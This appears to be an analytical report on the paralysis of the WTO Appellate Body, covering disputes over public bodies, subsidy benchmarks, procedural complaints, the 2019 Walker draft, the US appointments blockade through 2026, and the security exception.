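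In these two disputes, Commerce lost when it relied on ownership and won when it had gathered more evidence. USTR's claim that the definition threatens to put a "potentially vast number" of state-owned firms beyond the subsidy rules therefore looks too strong. The 2011 article *What Is a 'Public Body' for the Purpose of Determining a Subsidy* had already suggested that the new test, though uncertain, had not clearly narrowed what the rules cover. The test does burden investigators, however, and the government they are investigating holds much of the evidence they need.

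### The 2019 dissent

One of the three members who heard the DS437 appeal wrote a separate opinion in the WTO Appellate Body's 2019 report. On public bodies, the member accepted the outcome, which favored the United States, but rejected the majority's reasoning. The member thought governmental authority was one way to identify a public body, and that the "original mistake" in 2011 was to make it a necessary element. Later rulings had kept the phrase but added criteria that seemed to undermine it. The member blamed "undue emphasis on 'precedent'", which had "locked in a flawed interpretation".

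USTR quotes this opinion at length, with good reason. The United States had long complained that the tribunal could not drop a bad reading, and now a member of the tribunal agreed, in a part of the case that the United States had won.

### A vague word and a silent text

In the zeroing cases, the United States could argue that the members had never agreed on a rule. Here they had plainly agreed that support from public bodies counts, and a tribunal could not apply that rule without deciding which bodies it covered. The charge that the tribunal invented an obligation is therefore weaker in this case. The dissenting member's criticism that the tribunal turned a flexible term into a fixed formula is more convincing.

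Either definition would have helped some countries at the expense of others. The control reading makes it easier to charge duties on goods from countries with many state-owned firms, above all China. The authority reading requires the importing country's investigators to find more evidence, and if they cannot, its producers have to compete with subsidised goods.

Several governments' positions matched their interests. Japan, Mexico and Turkey supported the control reading, and Japan's own investigators had relied on the Korean government's control over companies in a case about memory chips. India, Norway and Saudi Arabia opposed that reading, and India's steel exporters also faced American countervailing duties.

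The United States had more support on this issue than on zeroing. When the members adopted the 2011 ruling, seven others shared its concerns, including the European Union, Japan and Mexico, which had all challenged American zeroing. In January 2020 the trade ministers of the United States, the European Union and Japan jointly declared that an entity can be a public body without governmental authority. The declaration was not binding, and an authoritative interpretation would in practice have needed China's agreement too.

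### The other contested readings

USTR argues that the tribunal's errors favored "non-market economies at the expense of market economies". Two of USTR's other complaints concern the same kind of investigation into Chinese goods. After showing that a state-owned mill is a public body, Commerce must show that the mill sold its steel too cheaply, which requires a market price for comparison. If the state dominates the industry, Chinese prices may be distorted, so Commerce has used prices from other countries.

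The agreement does not mention foreign prices, but the Appellate Body allowed them in 2004, as the United States had urged. Hart and Murrill point out that the United States was asking for something the text did not contain. The United States objects to the conditions the Appellate Body attached later. In the 2019 ruling it lost on this point in four proceedings, because Commerce had described state influence over whole sectors without explaining how it distorted the price of each input. The dissenting member objected that the panel had discarded hundreds of pages of analysis and evidence without properly examining them.

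The dispute over double remedies arises when Commerce charges both a countervailing duty and an anti-dumping duty. Suppose a pipe would sell for 100 without state help, and a subsidy of 20 lowers its price to 80 both in China and abroad. Ordinarily, Commerce would compare those two prices, find no dumping, and charge only a countervailing duty of 20. For a non-market economy, however, it replaces the price in China with one built from costs in market economies, here 100. The dumping margin is then also 20, and the two duties add up to 40, twice the subsidy.

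The European Union pointed out in DS379 that the overlap between anti-dumping and countervailing duties varies, because subsidies do not always lower prices. The Appellate Body agreed with China that such overlaps were unlawful. China later challenged the United States for failing to look for them in what USTR counted as 25 countervailing duty proceedings.

Two further complaints, about safeguards and product regulations, have no special connection with China. Safeguards are temporary barriers that a country may raise against a surge of imports. The Appellate Body required countries to first demonstrate "unforeseen developments", although it acknowledged that the text gave "no express guidance" on when, where or how to do so. By USTR's count, all but one of the challenged safeguards failed. The complaint about product regulations covers measures such as the American rules on country-of-origin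 labels for meat, which the Appellate Body ruled against in 2012.

| Issue | Rule in the text | Appellate Body's reading | American objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-country benchmarks | Investigators judge a price against "prevailing market conditions" in the country that provides the goods | They may use foreign prices if they show that government intervention distorts domestic ones; state dominance alone is not enough | The text contains no such test, and a state-run economy may offer no market price for measuring the distortion |
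| Double remedies | Countervailing duties must be in "appropriate amounts"; the express ban on doubling up covers only export subsidies | A duty is not appropriate if an anti-dumping duty already offsets the same subsidy | The phrase concerns the collection of duties, not their calculation, and members agreed to no wider ban |
| "Unforeseen developments" | A country may use safeguards if such developments lead to a harmful surge in imports | Its authorities must demonstrate the developments in a published report before it acts | No agreement requires this, and the burden of proof belongs to the country that complains |
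| "Detrimental impact" | Imports must receive "treatment no less favourable" than similar domestic goods | A regulation that harms imports' chances in the market can break the rule even if it ignores origin; the technical standards agreement excuses legitimate distinctions, while the GATT allows only listed exceptions | Neutral regulations become open to challenge, and identical words have different meanings in two agreements |

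## The procedural complaints and the 2019 offer to meet them

The Appellate Body interpreted the Dispute Settlement Understanding (DSU) as well as the trade agreements, so it had the final say on the limits of its own powers. The United States complained that it read those limits loosely. Some of these complaints are well founded. By late 2019 most other WTO members were ready to restate the limits in writing, but the United States turned them down.

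### The 90-day limit

The clearest breach is of the 90-day limit on appeals. USTR counts 101 appeals between 1996 and a 2011 dispute over Chinese tires. The tribunal finished 87 of them on time. In the other 14, it asked the parties for more time and they agreed, usually in "deeming letters" in which they promised to treat the late report as on time.

In the tires case, the tribunal took 104 days without getting the parties' consent to exceed the 90-day limit. The United States complained about the delay even though it had won. Japan, Australia, Chile, Argentina, Costa Rica and Guatemala raised similar concerns. Late reports then became normal. Excluding two very large disputes over aircraft subsidies, the average appeal took about 90 days before the tires case and about 133 days after it. USTR found that no appeal since May 2014 had met the limit.

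The tribunal blamed its delays on complex cases and a shortage of staff. South Centre's *Lights Go Out at the WTO's Appellate Body* (2019), a paper from a think tank of developing countries, also mentions filings of hundreds of pages, long hearings and translation into French and Spanish. Individual appeals had grown, and USTR argues that the tribunal caused this itself by reviewing facts and deciding questions it could have left open. The number of appeals does not seem to have been the problem. The first 101 came at about seven a year, and the later ones came more slowly if the 146 decisions that Miranda and Sánchez Miranda count are comparable.

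Whatever the cause, the treaty's text supports this complaint, because the tribunal had no power to extend its own deadline. The parties could not extend it either, so the 14 late reports before 2011 also broke the rule, with everyone's agreement. Hart and Murrill suggest that the United States may have minded the lack of consultation more than the delay.

By September 2019 the United States was arguing that a report issued after the deadline was not an "Appellate Body report", so the rule of reverse consensus did not apply to it. On that view, a losing government could once again block a ruling by objecting to it.

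### Members who stayed on

The Dispute Settlement Body (DSB) appoints Appellate Body members for four-year terms, but the Appellate Body's own working procedures let them stay longer. Under Rule 15, a member whose term had ended could finish any appeal already assigned to them if the Appellate Body authorised it and notified the DSB. In 2008 one member joined a case three days before leaving office. Others kept working for more than a year after their terms ended. When the Appellate Body ruled on European aircraft subsidies in May 2018, two of the members deciding the case had already finished their terms, one of them in June 2017. By then the United States was blocking the selection of successors.

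The DSU neither permits nor forbids Appellate Body members to finish appeals after their terms end, but it requires the tribunal to draw up working procedures. Rule 15 of those procedures allows the practice. Hart and Murrill describe the rule as a pragmatic way to fill the gap, since a half-finished appeal might otherwise have to start again with a new member. The tribunal pointed out that other international courts let departing judges finish their cases. USTR replies that governments wrote such a rule into the statute of the International Court of Justice, whereas WTO members never agreed to Rule 15.

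India had made much the same objection in February 1996. It understood the practical need but thought the DSB should have to approve each extension. A power to write procedures does not obviously include a power to decide who sits on the tribunal, so the American and Indian reading is somewhat better, though still arguable. The tribunal maintained that, until recently, no government had objected in the DSB when the members adopted a report signed under Rule 15.

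### Facts and domestic law

Appeals are supposed to leave the facts to the panel, but the DSU also provides that a panel "should make an objective assessment" of them. In 1998 the Appellate Body treated this as a duty, so a losing party could appeal by arguing that the panel had breached it. At first the party had to show an "egregious error" that called the panel's good faith into question. By 2011 the Appellate Body asked only whether the panel had given a "reasoned and adequate" explanation and treated the evidence even-handedly.

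According to USTR, parties responded by rearguing their entire cases on appeal. USTR also says the Appellate Body read "should" as mandatory when this gave it more authority, but treated the 90-day deadline as optional even though the text says "shall".

Some review of this kind is easy to defend, since the tribunal existed to correct bad reports, such as one from a panel that ignored one side's evidence. The lower threshold is harder to defend. Hart and Murrill think it could let the tribunal second-guess facts in a way that conflicts with the DSU.

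The dispute over domestic law is harder. When a government challenges another country's statute, somebody has to decide what the statute means before deciding whether it breaks a WTO rule. The United States regards the statute's meaning as a question of fact, which the panel should settle for good, and only whether it breaks the rule as a question of law. In 2002 the Appellate Body reviewed an American statute that restricted trademarks connected with businesses the Cuban government had confiscated. It interpreted the statute for itself, although it largely agreed with the panel's reading.

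USTR cites at least ten instances in which panels took the American view that the meaning of domestic law is a fact, and lists Canada, China, the European Union, India and Mexico among the members that had argued the same in their own cases. The opposing argument is that an appeals tribunal bound by a panel's misreading would have to rule on a law that does not exist. Hart and Murrill add that courts everywhere struggle to separate law from fact, and that the Appellate Body sometimes declined to review a panel's account of domestic law. They see the Appellate Body's practice as inconsistent more than as a general attempt to gain power.

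### Saying too much, or too little

In 2016 the Appellate Body decided a case that Panama had brought against Argentina, whose financial rules put countries "not cooperating for tax transparency purposes" at a disadvantage. The rules could be unlawfully discriminatory only if the services from the different countries were comparable, and the panel had found that they were. The Appellate Body reversed that finding, which defeated Panama's whole case, but then wrote another 46 pages on the remaining issues because they had "implications for the interpretation" of the WTO agreement on services.

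The United States calls such passages advisory opinions. The DSU's stated aim is to resolve disputes, and the Appellate Body accepted in 1997 that the DSU did not encourage it to "make law" outside a particular dispute. Its defenders cite its duty to address every issue raised in an appeal, and Panama had raised these issues in its appeal. USTR replies that the Appellate Body can address an issue by explaining why it need not decide it, as it had done in other cases.

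That reading is sensible, but the text does not require it. In 2018 Ricardo Ramírez-Hernández, a former Appellate Body member, asked governments to resolve the tension between the duty to address every issue and the aim of settling disputes. Other WTO members shared the American concern. In a 2008 dispute about retaliation over hormone-treated beef, the Appellate Body found no violation but recommended that the parties start further proceedings. Nine other WTO members joined the United States in criticising this.

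The United States also complains that some rulings contained too little. Under Article 19.1, a panel or the Appellate Body that finds a measure breaks the rules "shall recommend" that the government bring it into line. The Appellate Body held that panels could leave out the recommendation if the measure had expired during the case. The wording favors the United States, which also worries that a government could escape a recommendation by replacing an illegal measure every year. But as Hart and Murrill point out, telling a government to fix a law it has already repealed looks rather like an advisory opinion.

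The charge that the tribunal intruded on other WTO bodies is the weakest. In a 2012 ruling on American aircraft subsidies, the tribunal explained how the DSB should start a procedure for collecting information about subsidies. USTR objects that this was for the DSB to decide. But the European Union had raised the question in its appeal, and the United States had offered its own answer without objecting to the tribunal ruling on it. USTR also cites a 2016 letter in which the tribunal's members supported a colleague whose reappointment the United States opposed. The letter may have been unwise, but it left the decision to the DSB.

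### Who writes the rulings

USTR objects to rules imposed by "three individuals sitting in Geneva". Those three had help from the Appellate Body's own secretariat, and permanent lawyers in the WTO Secretariat assist the panels. Panelists usually have other jobs and may serve only once, while the staff work on one case after another and do not sign the reports.

In *Who Writes the Rulings of the World Trade Organization?* (2019), the trade lawyer Joost Pauwelyn and the political scientist Krzysztof Pelc used computer analysis to compare the language of the rulings with the writing of the people who might have drafted them. They concluded that the staff had more influence over the writing of panel reports than the panelists did.

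Comparing writing styles can suggest who drafted a ruling but not who decided the case, and judges in many national courts also sign opinions drafted by their clerks. The finding still matters for the American complaint because governments choose the Appellate Body's members and can refuse to reappoint them, while the Director-General appoints the Secretariat's staff. Lawyers who work on case after case may also be more attached to earlier rulings than a panelist who serves once. If so, replacing the seven members would not necessarily have changed how the tribunal reasoned.

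The United States has also called for a more modest Secretariat in two recent papers, but their passages on the Secretariat do not deal with the drafting of rulings, where staff interpretations would have the most effect. In December 2025, USTR described the Secretariat's role as "fundamentally administrative, not substantive" and objected to its research, its social media posts and its comments on governments' trade policies. In March 2026, the United States suggested regular reports on what the staff produce, who approved it and what it cost. It also suggested that members consider how to stop the staff from assessing members' policies without approval, and whether to tell the staff to avoid "interpreting or pronouncing on Members' obligations" in public communications.

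### What Walker offered

In December 2018 the WTO's members agreed to hold informal talks on the American complaints. The talks began in January 2019, with David Walker, New Zealand's ambassador, as facilitator. On October 15, 2019, Walker presented a draft decision based on governments' proposals and on the points where he thought their views had converged (Walker 2019, *Informal Process on Matters Related to the Functioning of the Appellate Body*).

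| Subject | Walker's draft | Compared with existing rules and practice |
|---|---|---|
| Vacancies | Only WTO members may appoint; the DSB must fill vacancies as they arise, and selection starts automatically 180 days before a term ends | The duty already existed; the automatic start was new |
| Departing members | They take no new cases in their last 60 days, and may finish an appeal if the hearing took place before their term ended | Narrowed Rule 15, but gave the practice the members' approval |
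| Deadline | The tribunal must report within 90 days, unless the parties agree to more time because of unusual complexity, numerous appeals or an emergency | Restated the limit and brought back the practice of asking the parties |
| Facts | The meaning of domestic law is a fact, and nobody may appeal it; the tribunal may not review the facts afresh, and governments should stop asking it to | Adopted the American position |
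| Unnecessary opinions | The tribunal may not decide issues that neither party raised, and may address the others only as far as the dispute requires | Adopted most of the American position |
| Precedent | Rulings create no precedent, but panels and the tribunal should take earlier reports into account where they find them relevant | Left out the "cogent reasons" test |
| Overreach | Rulings cannot add to or diminish rights and obligations; anti-dumping cases must follow Article 17.6(ii) | Restated the existing text |
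| Dialogue | Members meet the tribunal at least once a year, without discussing pending cases or individual members | New |

The offer was substantial. The clause on domestic law would have taken a class of questions away from the tribunal, and South Centre worried that it would stop the tribunal from examining mixed questions of law and fact. The United States would also have kept its veto, because the draft made only the start of the selection process automatic and still required consensus for the appointment itself.

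A revised version of November 28 added an admission that the Appellate Body "has, in some respects, not been functioning as intended".

The draft offered very little on the charge of overreach, which mattered most to the United States. South Centre presents the reference to Article 17.6(ii) as a concession over zeroing, but acknowledges that it "adds nothing to the existing rules". The tribunal had already claimed to be following that article in the zeroing cases. The draft also provided no remedy if the tribunal ignored the new decision, which the tribunal itself would have interpreted.

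Even the legal force of the decision was uncertain. Walker relied on the members' ordinary decision-making power under Article IX:1, not their power under Article IX:2 to adopt binding interpretations. The tribunal had been willing to treat ordinary decisions as agreements about what a text means, but that was one of the practices the United States condemned.

### The refusal

Dennis Shea, the American ambassador to the WTO, rejected the draft on December 9, 2019, two days before the Appellate Body lost its quorum. He wanted the other WTO members to explain first why the Appellate Body had felt "free to disregard the clear text of the agreements". He argued that if the rules were already clear, unclear wording had not caused the breaches and repeating the rules would not end them. The United States had said in October that new language would only "paper over" the problem. It now predicted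 that the Appellate Body would claim it was already following the new text. A year later, according to *Some Comments on the Trump Administration's Final Statement to the DSB* (2020), Shea told the DSB that the talks had shown the Appellate Body "thinks it did no wrong".

This argument is strong for only some of the clauses. A tribunal that believes it has never added to anyone's obligations, or decided more than was "necessary", can sincerely promise not to do so and carry on as before. But anyone can count 90 days or check whether a hearing took place before a member's term ended, and a government could point to the clause on domestic law as soon as the tribunal reinterpreted a statute. The tribunal might have broken these rules too, but it could not easily have denied it.

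Critics did not believe that the United States wanted a solution. In *The Myth of No WTO Precedent*, a blog post written on the day of Shea's speech, Charnovitz (2019) called the speech "replete with misstatements". India's ambassador complained of brinkmanship driven by "pique and prejudice". South Centre accuses the United States of changing its demands, and reports that the United States responded to the admission in the November draft by demanding "unambiguous language" that the tribunal had gone "astray".

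The United States also held up the WTO's budget for several days over a new complaint about pay. Appellate Body members received a monthly retainer and a fee for each day worked, so they earned more when an appeal took longer. USTR says their pay could total about 300,000 Swiss francs a year. It was fair to question this incentive, but the United States did so only weeks before the Appellate Body lost its quorum.

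South Centre concludes that the United States was blocking the tribunal to win other concessions, such as rules on digital trade and fewer privileges for developing countries. South Centre's evidence is mostly indirect. It cites a congressional resolution that listed wider WTO reforms, and calls from American institutions to make any deal on the tribunal conditional on new trade rules. These show that people in Washington saw a chance to bargain, but not that the administration would have lifted its block in return.

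Either account is hard to test because the United States did not say what it would accept. USTR published its long report two months after the refusal, but the stated aim was to explain the problem, and "not dictate solutions". If the United States mainly wanted faster appeals and a narrower scope of review, it could have accepted much of what Walker offered. It had less reason to accept if it had stopped trusting the tribunal to read any text as written, because the same tribunal would have interpreted the new text.

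## The appointments blockade, 2011 to 2026

By the time the United States turned down Walker's draft in December 2019, it had been withholding support from Appellate Body members for eight years, at first one person at a time. Before 2011, it had relied on complaints and negotiation. In the Trade Act of 2002, as Hart and Murrill recount, Congress told American negotiators to seek changes to the WTO agreements requiring panels and the Appellate Body to defer to the "fact-finding and technical expertise" of American investigators. The negotiators never got those changes, and the zeroing rulings went against the United States.

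### From one seat to all seven

Jennifer Hillman, an American nominated by the United States, was the first member to lose US support. In 2011, as her first term was ending, USTR decided not to back her for a second. It reportedly had no other candidate "in mind", but thought that her reappointment "did not align with the administration's plans for the institution". That explanation does not refer to any ruling, so it is only an inference that she lost the seat because of her decisions. In 2014 the Obama administration opposed James Gathii, Kenya's nominee.

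In May 2016 the same administration blocked a second term for Seung Wha Chang of South Korea because of the content of his rulings. The American delegation told the DSB on May 23 that it was not the tribunal's role "to engage in abstract discussions". Eight days later, the former members of the Appellate Body sent the DSB's chairman their joint letter defending the tribunal.

One weakness in the United States' case against Chang was that it held one person responsible for rulings that three members had decided together. The veto also gave members who hoped for a second term a reason to think about how Washington would receive their next ruling.

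The members later filled the contested seats by consensus. Until then, the US veto had affected who sat on the Appellate Body without stopping it from hearing appeals.

That changed under President Donald Trump, whose administration blocked every appointment as terms ran out. In November 2017, 23 WTO members began proposing at each DSB meeting that the selection of new Appellate Body members start (Pan, 2025, *Breaking the Impasse of Appointing Members of the WTO Appellate Body*). A year later, twelve WTO members, including the European Union, China, India and Canada, proposed amendments to the DSU, but the United States showed no interest. Walker's talks followed. On December 10, 2019, the terms of Ujal Singh Bhatia of India and Thomas Graham of the United States expired, leaving one Appellate Body member, too few to hear an appeal. That member's term ended in November 2020.

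President Joe Biden's administration kept blocking appointments and tied any change to the outcome of talks on reforming dispute settlement. In February 2021 its delegation told the DSB that the United States had been explaining its concerns for more than 16 years, under several administrations.

### The talks of 2022 to 2024

At a conference in Geneva in June 2022, WTO trade ministers set a 2024 deadline for a working dispute settlement system. Trade β Blog's *WTO reform talks from 2022* (2026) traces what happened next. Marco Molina, Guatemala's deputy ambassador, coordinated informal talks from February 2023. The United States supported them and circulated a paper that July, but it contained no proposals. By February 2024 Molina had a draft decision, and according to Pan, only the part on appeals remained open. That month Molina reportedly lost his post, and his talks ended.

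Formal negotiations began that spring, and Usha Dwarka-Canabady took charge of them in May. Many governments wanted to keep the Appellate Body with moderate reforms, while the United States wanted to remove the appeal stage. Its delegate said the United States did not view "a standing Appellate Body as the only way" to help members resolve disputes. The members missed their deadline. In September 2026, Trade β Blog wrote that positions had reportedly moved closer on only one subject, better access for developing countries, and that it knew of no progress on that subject since December 2024.

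These talks are the closest available test of what the United States would have accepted. Under Trump in 2019, it had refused to discuss new wording until other members explained the Appellate Body's behavior. Under Biden, it negotiated for two years, and the sticking point was whether there should be an appeals tribunal at all. It is therefore doubtful that a better-drafted version of Walker's principles would have ended the blockade.

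### The 102nd attempt

After Trump returned to office in January 2025, the United States kept objecting, for broader reasons. When it blocked the proposal for the 90th time, in September 2025, it said it would advance its own interests while preserving its sovereignty (Kanth 2025, *US blocks Appellate Body appointments, highlighting its sovereignty*).

On February 24, 2026, the United States blocked the proposal to fill the Appellate Body's vacancies for the 95th time. At the same meeting, it appealed against a panel ruling on tax credits under the US Inflation Reduction Act, even though only the Appellate Body, which it was keeping empty, could hear the appeal. *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional* (Kanth, 2026) calls this "rather contradictory". Despite the contradiction, the appeal made sense as a tactic because the Dispute Settlement Body (DSB) cannot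 adopt a panel report while an appeal is pending. On the same day, Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, gave a speech at the University of Virginia titled "Don't Let International Law Get in the Way of Peace and Prosperity", according to a footnote in the United States' *US Further Perspectives on WTO Reform* (2026).

Trade ministers meeting in Yaoundé, Cameroon, spent a day on WTO reform in March and achieved nothing of substance. In April the American delegation told the DSB that governments would have to reflect on "whether it is possible to achieve a reformed system" before more talks could be productive. According to USTR's *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting* (2026), the delegation also questioned the point of putting appointments on the agenda again, saying that filling the seats would "restore the conditions that produced those problems in the first place".

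The United States blocked Appellate Body appointments for the 100th time in September 2026, as Law360's *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time* reported. At the next meeting, on October 27, it presented 56 examples of what it considered overreach, dating from 2000 to 2019. By then hardly anyone expected news from this agenda item. The WTO Secretariat published no story on the meeting, which had happened very rarely since its series began in 2008. A spokesman explained that it reports on DSB meetings "when there are substantive developments". Trade β Blog's *Why is a top trade publication reporting on a months-old WTO meeting?* (2026) criticised the omission, but also assumed that there was "almost certainly nothing new" on appointments.

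The 56 examples are instances where the United States, itself a litigant, thinks the tribunal went too far. A single ruling can supply several of them, and other countries might count differently, so dividing 56 by the tribunal's 146 decisions would not give an error rate. In the zeroing cases, for example, the United States regards each extension of the ban as a new obligation, while the exporting countries see the same obligation applied to another method.

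On November 24 Colombia introduced the proposal for the 102nd time, now on behalf of 132 members. The United States refused again, arguing that the breaches had become systemic while nobody addressed them. It also rejected the idea that the Appellate Body should operate fully while reform talks continued. More than 25 members spoke in support of the proposal, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026).

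Colombia replied that reform talks do not excuse members from their duty under the DSU to fill vacancies "as they arise". The DSU does contain that duty, but it also lets any member object without giving a reason. The sponsors can argue that a member who rejects all candidates in advance prevents the DSB from doing what the treaty requires. The United States can answer that allowing objections only for approved reasons would greatly weaken the right to object. Governments used to take such conflicts between provisions to the Appellate Body.

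The reform talks had meanwhile moved closer to the American position. An information session in October partly covered making panel reports final, which would end appeals. The United States thanked the chair for summarising an earlier session, but cautioned against any future report that tried to summarise members' views.

### Why the United States did it

American officials have consistently justified the blockade by saying that the Appellate Body imposed rules on the United States without its consent. In the April 2026 statement, they argued that the limits on the tribunal protect American sovereignty by keeping the country from becoming subject to rules "that the U.S. Congress has not approved". In its 2020 report, USTR said that governments, unlike Appellate Body members, answer to citizens whose livelihoods depend on WTO decisions.

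There is good evidence that US officials meant this complaint. Presidents of both parties kept it up for two decades. The United States also criticised the tribunal in cases it had won, such as the Chinese tires dispute, and in cases where its own laws were not at issue, such as Panama's complaint against Argentina. Objecting to a ruling in one's favor carries little risk, but a government that cared only about results would have had no reason to do it.

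The claim that WTO rulings imposed rules on Congress is overstated, though. A ruling does not change American law, and Congress can leave it unimplemented for decades. At the April meeting the United States reported on four rulings it had not fully complied with. One concerned anti-dumping duties on Japanese steel, and the latest report on it was the 269th addendum to the original. The administration promised, as before, to "confer with the U.S. Congress". Such rulings can still expose American exporters to retaliation.

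The objection was also selective. The United States had welcomed gap-filling when it wanted to use foreign prices to measure subsidies. It also does not oppose all binding rulings. At the same April meeting, it agreed to let India and Taiwan postpone a decision on a panel report while keeping reverse consensus available for adopting the report later. Agreeing was easy because both governments had asked for this, but it suggests that the United States objected more to the appeals tribunal than to automatic adoption.

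Protection of domestic industry explains this selectiveness. Congress's 2002 instructions and nearly all of USTR's later complaints about how the tribunal read the agreements concerned trade remedies, the duties and other barriers that governments use against unfairly cheap or suddenly surging imports. Kelly Ann Shaw, who argued American cases before the Appellate Body and later worked in Trump's White House, told a congressional committee that some appellate rulings "stripped away tools" that the United States had used to defend its businesses and workers (Shaw, 2026, *Advancing America's Interests at the World Trade Organization's 14th Ministerial Conference*).

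These two motives are hard to separate, because the United States most often defended practices that the text did not clearly forbid in trade remedy cases. An official could sincerely believe that nobody had agreed to ban zeroing and also want to keep it to protect the steel industry. The high American loss rate does not help much to distinguish the motives, because a biased tribunal and a defendant with many unlawful duties would both produce it.

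China is a less convincing explanation of how the conflict began. The American list of 56 examples starts in 2000, before China joined the WTO in 2001, and India, the European Union, Canada, Japan, Mexico and others brought the zeroing cases. China does help to explain why the conflict lasted. Shaw describes the WTO as not designed for a large non-market economy, and points out that the United States has won more than 20 disputes against China without getting closer to solving the problem of excess industrial capacity. She thinks the WTO's inability to negotiate new rules "may inadvertently benefit the United States", because China and other members cannot use new rules to constrain it.

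A preference for bargaining is the easiest motive to document in recent years. The United States won a dispute over Indonesia's restrictions on imports of fruit, vegetables and animal products, and in April 2026 it was still complaining that Indonesia had not complied. It told the DSB that it now looked to a bilateral trade agreement, signed that February, in which Indonesia promised to address American concerns about its import licences. Shaw lists other concessions in the agreement, including acceptance of American vehicle safety standards. She credits the president's "unique leverage" and says the deals went well beyond what talks in Geneva could have achieved. She advises Congress to accept the WTO as it now is and negotiate new rules elsewhere.

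A government that expects to win concessions by using tariffs as leverage has little use for a tribunal with power over both sides, which could rule against those tariffs. In November 2026, for example, Brazil asked for a panel on additional American duties of 25 and 12.5 percent. The United States objected, as any defendant may at the first request, and instead offered to talk to Brazil about "fairness and reciprocity."

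But most of this evidence dates from 2025 and 2026, so it does not show that Obama's officials reasoned this way when they refused to reappoint Chang and then agreed to fill the seat. Shaw was also defending an administration in which she had served, so her concessions about the benefits of paralysis are more useful than her claim that nobody tried harder to reform the WTO.

The dates best fit the explanation that the motives for the blockade accumulated. The United States cast its first vetoes because it objected to particular rulings, mostly about import duties. By 2019 it distrusted the tribunal itself. Later it found that it could manage without an appeals tribunal, and could even use its absence to stop rulings it disliked, so it had less reason to state its conditions for bringing the tribunal back.

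### Why the others did not vote

Support for the proposal grew from 23 members in 2017 to 130 by September 2023 and 132 in November 2026. The WTO has 166 members, so a simple majority is 84 and the three-quarters majority required for an authoritative interpretation is 125. The number of sponsors has exceeded both thresholds for years, although sponsoring the proposal does not commit a member to vote for it over American objections.

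Several lawyers have urged WTO members to fill the Appellate Body's seats by majority vote. According to Pan, the Dutch law professor Pieter Jan Kuijper suggested this in 2017, and others joined the debate, including Jennifer Hillman, the American who had failed to get a second term in 2011.

The legal argument for a vote begins with Article IX:1 of the agreement that founded the WTO. Under it, members must continue their practice of deciding by consensus, but where they cannot reach one, they must decide by a majority of the votes cast, with one vote each. The DSB is an exception because Article 2.4 of the DSU requires it to act by consensus, and a footnote to Article IX:1 confirms that this applies whenever the General Council meets as the DSB. Supporters of a vote would therefore have the General Council make the appointments in its own name, since the same governments sit on both bodies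 but can decide by majority in the General Council.

The obvious objection is that the DSU assigns the appointment of Appellate Body members to the DSB, and that the consensus rule would protect nobody if governments could escape it by reconvening under another name. Supporters answer that the DSU also requires WTO members to fill vacancies, and that the General Council has general authority over the WTO's work when one of its parts has stopped functioning.

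Pan tries to strengthen that answer with the law of international organisations. The agreement that founded the WTO is a constitution as well as a contract, and Pan argues that interpreters of such a treaty should give special weight to what the organisation needs to work. A reading that lets the General Council revive the tribunal would then be better than one that lets a single member disable it. Pan acknowledges that this approach also gives weight to an organisation's established practice, and the WTO's practice is to decide by consensus.

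Another difficulty is that the argument asks governments to override an explicit voting rule for the sake of the treaty's broader purpose, which is very close to what the United States accuses the Appellate Body of doing. Washington could present a tribunal appointed on that basis as its best example yet of this overreach. It would probably also deny that the tribunal's reports qualified for reverse consensus, as it did in 2019 with late reports. The new members might then have to rule on the validity of their own appointments.

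Geraldo Vidigal argued in 2020 that appointing Appellate Body members by majority vote would undermine the rule of law. The title of his 2021 article asks whether the consensus requirement is a "loophole or fire alarm". If it is a loophole, one government is exploiting a drafting oversight and the others may close it. If it is a fire alarm, it exists so that a government can force the others to deal with a tribunal that has gone wrong, and a majority vote would remove that power. The treaty text does not settle which reading is correct. The second deserves some weight because governments had no other practical way to correct the tribunal, but a rule that lets one of them block appointments for nine years is badly designed.

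The political objections probably mattered more than the legal ones. Most governments value the custom of avoiding contested votes because it protects them too. India has used its veto to hold up a ban on duties on electronic transmissions, and Shaw complains that India held more than 160 other members "hostage". The United States blocked appointments in much the same way. A government that outvoted the United States would find it harder to insist on consensus later, when it was in the minority. Trade β Blog finds that members disagree about most details of WTO reform but broadly agree on keeping consensus.

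Some members also wanted changes to the Appellate Body and, as Pan notes, worried that a vote would cost them their leverage. The blockade helped these members as well as the government that imposed it, because the Appellate Body's defenders would have had little reason to negotiate about its faults once it was working again.

It was also unclear how the United States, the largest single contributor to the WTO's budget, would respond to a vote on appointments. The treaty allows the General Council to adopt the budget by a two-thirds majority, but in practice it too has passed by consensus, so a vote on appointments could easily have led to a vote on the budget. The United States might also have refused to take part in appeals. The sponsors would then have had a tribunal only for disputes among themselves, which they could set up without a vote by agreeing to arbitrate each other's appeals,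 as some of them did in April 2020.

Pan proposes that the General Council appoint fewer than seven members by majority vote. Three would be enough to hear an appeal, and leaving the other seats empty would show that the vote was an emergency measure, with full restoration left to a later consensus. This might reassure governments that fear a precedent for majority voting, but it would do nothing to satisfy the United States. Pan presents it as a backup plan rather than the best way forward, one that could strengthen the sponsors' position in negotiations even if they never used it.

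A threat to vote can have that effect only if the United States thinks the other members might carry it out. It has little reason to think so after 102 failed proposals and no vote.

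## National security: who decides whether the exception applies

In the disputes over zeroing and public bodies, the United States complained that the Appellate Body had misread particular rules. On national security it goes further and denies that anyone at the WTO may judge whether a government has met the conditions of the security exception. The Appellate Body never ruled on that exception, but panels have done so since 2019. In December 2022 they ruled against the United States over its metal tariffs and its labelling of goods from Hong Kong.

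The exception is Article XXI of the GATT, whose wording dates from 1947. Paragraph (b) lets a government take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its "essential security interests". The action must also relate to nuclear materials, relate to trade in arms and military supplies, or be "taken in time of war or other emergency in international relations". The WTO agreements on services and intellectual property contain matching exceptions.

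### How far "which it considers" reaches

All sides accept that the words "which it considers" leave some of the decision to the government. The United States reads them as applying to the whole paragraph, so the government decides what its security requires and also whether there is a war or an emergency. Lawyers call such a clause self-judging. USTR's *Integrated Executive Summary of the United States of America* (2021), written for the dispute over metal tariffs, argues that states have an inherent right to protect themselves and "have not agreed to subject the exercise of this right to legal review". On the opposing reading, the government judges whether its action is necessary, but a panel checks whether one of the three circumstances exists.

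Suppose a government limits shoe imports, arguing that its army needs a domestic supplier of boots. On the American reading, a panel would record that the government had invoked Article XXI and close the case, while on the other reading it would ask what war or emergency the government had in mind. Sweden imposed a similar quota on footwear in 1975. *The Conundrum of the Essential Security Exception* (2024), a law journal article, reviews this and other episodes and concludes that state practice does not support an entirely self-judging clause.

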